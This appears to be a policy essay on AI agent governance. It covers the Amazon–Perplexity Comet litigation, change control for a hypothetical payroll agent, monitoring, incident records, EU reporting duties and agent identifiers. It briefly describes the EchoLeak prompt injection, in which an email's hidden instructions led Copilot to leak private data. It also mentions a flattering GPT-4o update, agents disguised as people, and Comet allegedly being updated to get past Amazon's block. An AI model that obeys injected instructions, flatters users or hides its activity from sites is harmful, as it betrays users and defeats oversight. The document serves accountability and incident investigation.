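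Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the company had "purposely configured" Comet to hide the assistant's activity, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon had put up a technical barrier that August and alleged that Perplexity released an update to get around it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition.

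In March 2026 a federal district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, soon paused that order and set it aside on 4 August. US anti-hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

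That conclusion depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. According to the court, Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. The court left open whether a more autonomous agent, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly, could break the same law. It also left open contract claims.

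Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeal concerned only a temporary order, so it didn't decide the case. Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. It now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

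Amazon also blocked Meta's assistant Muse that weekend. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords.

A store can reasonably expect to know when software is acting in a customer's account. But Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which is a commercial objection. If stores use identifiers to shut out rivals' agents, the makers of those agents will have a strong reason to hide them. If agents must be identified, large sites should therefore have to apply the same safety rules to every identified agent, including their own.

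### Fixed versions, notice and a way back

An identifier that names Larch 4.2 is of little use if the builder can change that version without telling anyone. Change control means deciding when each part may change, testing each change and recording it.

A host can offer a dated model version that stays the same, alongside a general name that always points to the newest version. Larch's builder can then choose when to switch, but only until the host retires the old version, as hosts eventually do to save money. An old version may also keep known security flaws.

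Advance notice gives customers time to test the new version. A useful notice would describe what changed, how the developer's test results differ and when the old version will stop working. Thirty days seems reasonable for most changes, but an urgent security fix shouldn't wait. Developers also need to update their documentation. Chan and colleagues point out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card.

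Running each test once after an update isn't enough, because a model can produce different outputs from the same input. If an update makes Larch mishandle a certain ticket 5% of the time, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and 20 runs still have a 36% chance. Merrow would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Returning to an earlier version limits the damage from a fault that testing missed. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI restored the earlier version within days. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites OpenAI's explanation that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI could reverse all of these changes because it controlled them. Merrow could reinstall an old scaffold but not an old ticket server, which runs on its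 author's computers. Restoring an earlier version also wouldn't repair any payroll code that Larch had already changed.

### Three safe changes that fail together

Suppose three of Larch's suppliers each make a small improvement in the same week of June. Each has tested its change with the versions of the other parts that were in use in May.

The ticket server's author starts sending comments ten at a time, with a note when there are more. The old model always requests the rest, so this change is harmless with it. The consultancy releases a version of the payroll model that makes fewer tool calls and usually doesn't request more comments. This is harmless with the old server, which sends every comment at once. The builder removes the ticket's latest comment from the approval screen because the model has already received it.

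A client then files a ticket asking for double pay on public holidays. The client adds in the eleventh comment that the new rate starts only in July.

| Changes in place | What happens to the July correction | Who tested this combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model receives it | All three firms |
| Any one | The model receives it | The firm that made the change |
| Approval screen, plus either the server or the model | The model receives it | Nobody |
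| Server and model | The model misses it, but Dana sees it on the screen | Nobody |
| All three | Neither the model nor Dana receives it | Nobody |

Larch applies double pay a month early, although every supplier tested its work. The error required all three changes. Merrow is the only party certain to have all three new parts together. It could keep a set of old tickets with known correct results, including some with long discussions, and rerun them whenever a part changes.

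To do that, Merrow has to know that something has changed. A dated bill of materials would reveal some changes, but not necessarily the one to the ticket server. The builder could rerun popular add-ons on sample tickets every night and warn customers when the results differ. Merrow could also install updates a few days apart, so a new fault is easier to trace to one of them.

### What NIST heard about monitoring

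*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects similar problems from people who work with AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

The paper divides monitoring into six categories: whether a system works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society. None of Larch's suppliers could monitor even the first two by itself. The host would notice slow responses, and the builder might receive crash reports, but only Merrow and its clients would notice if pay was wrong.

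Workshop participants said that visibility into other companies' applications is poor and that new features arrive faster than customers can check them. They also wanted clearer guidance on reporting incidents and responding to anomalies. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Rao and colleagues add that agent identifiers are not yet standardised or mature, which makes unexpected activity harder to track.

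The paper is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult. It doesn't measure how often monitoring fails or which methods work best, and it sets no requirements. NIST (2026) lists basic questions, such as how often to monitor, as still open.

### Records for investigating an incident

Ezell and colleagues are more specific about what companies should keep. They divide the causes of an agent incident into faults in the system's design, problems in its task or surroundings, and errors in carrying out the task. One incident can involve all three.

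Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could email hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal private data without the recipient clicking anything. Public notices described the flaw but didn't explain why Copilot's filters missed the instructions or why the model followed them. To find out, investigators would need the email, the inputs and outputs of each component, the model's written reasoning, and a history of changes to the defences. The written reasoning can mislead, because it doesn't always match how the model reached its output.

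The table applies Ezell and colleagues' list to the missed comment at Merrow.

| Record | Who probably has it | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log: everything that entered and left the model | Merrow; perhaps the host | Whether the model received the eleventh comment |
| Exact versions and settings | Builder, consultancy and host | How to rerun the ticket on the same system |
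| Change logs | Each supplier, for its own part | What changed in the week before the error |
| Tool records: version, instructions and replies | Server's author; partly Merrow | Whether the server's reply mentioned more comments |

Full logs can contain private data, so Ezell and colleagues would put only redacted extracts and basic facts in an incident report and keep the rest for investigators who request it. They suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period, and longer for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases. They cite the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. Thirty days would be too short for investigating a payroll error that an accountant finds at the end of the year.

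### When the cause lies between firms

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A month of wrong holiday pay probably wouldn't qualify, and Larch isn't a high-risk system when it edits payroll code, so the Act might not require any of Merrow's suppliers to report the error.

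Suppose Merrow uses Larch to recommend which programmers to dismiss, and the recommendations discriminate against women. This use makes Merrow the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 73, Merrow would have to report to a national authority once it had established that the system caused the discrimination, or that this was reasonably likely. The general deadline is 15 days after learning of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and the most widespread harm. Merrow could send an incomplete report first, which would help when the evidence is spread across five companies.

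Merrow would then have to investigate, and would have to tell the authority before altering the system in a way that might affect later analysis. But Merrow controls only its own copy of the scaffold and its own settings. The host could retire the model version the next day without knowing that anyone needed it. These duties will have little practical effect before the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

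If the underlying model poses systemic risk, its developer has a separate duty, already in force, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to trigger them. But the developer can't suspect this until it hears about the dismissals. The ticket server's author and the consultancy have no reporting duty under the Act.

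A national authority could therefore receive Merrow's report while the AI Office receives nothing. If both received reports, they might not realise that "Larch" and "general model, May 2026" referred to the same event. Regulators could easily fix this by giving each incident a shared number and asking for the exact version of every part. They should also be able to order every supplier to preserve its records as soon as the first report arrives, before anyone knows whose part was at fault.

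### Privacy and operators who leave the identifier out

An identifier that stays the same on every website could let companies track a person's agent, much as advertising cookies let them track people. This could expose someone who uses an agent to look for a domestic violence shelter, or to research an employer before reporting it for fraud. Chan and colleagues warn that even the times of an agent's actions could help reveal its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

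The issuer could reduce the risk by giving the agent a different code at each site and linking the codes only under a court order. The issuer's private list of these codes would still attract thieves and intrusive governments. Deleting old entries would protect users but leave investigators with fewer records.

A malicious operator can avoid all of this by running an open-weight model without an identifier, or can make the agent's visits look like a person's, as six of the agents in the AI Agent Index already did. Criminals can borrow an identifier or steal a signing key, and police could then accuse the wrong person. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence.

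Identifiers are most useful for tracing honest operators whose systems malfunction, and every company that supplies a part of Larch fits that description. They can hinder criminals only where a service can tell agents from people and refuses or limits unidentified agents. A bank is well placed to do this because it already checks its customers' identities and can require a signature before an agent moves money. Telephone companies could also require one before an agent makes thousands of calls. The case for requiring identification is much weaker for public information. A person can look up a labour ministry's overtime rates without giving a name, and should be able to send an agent to do so anonymously too.
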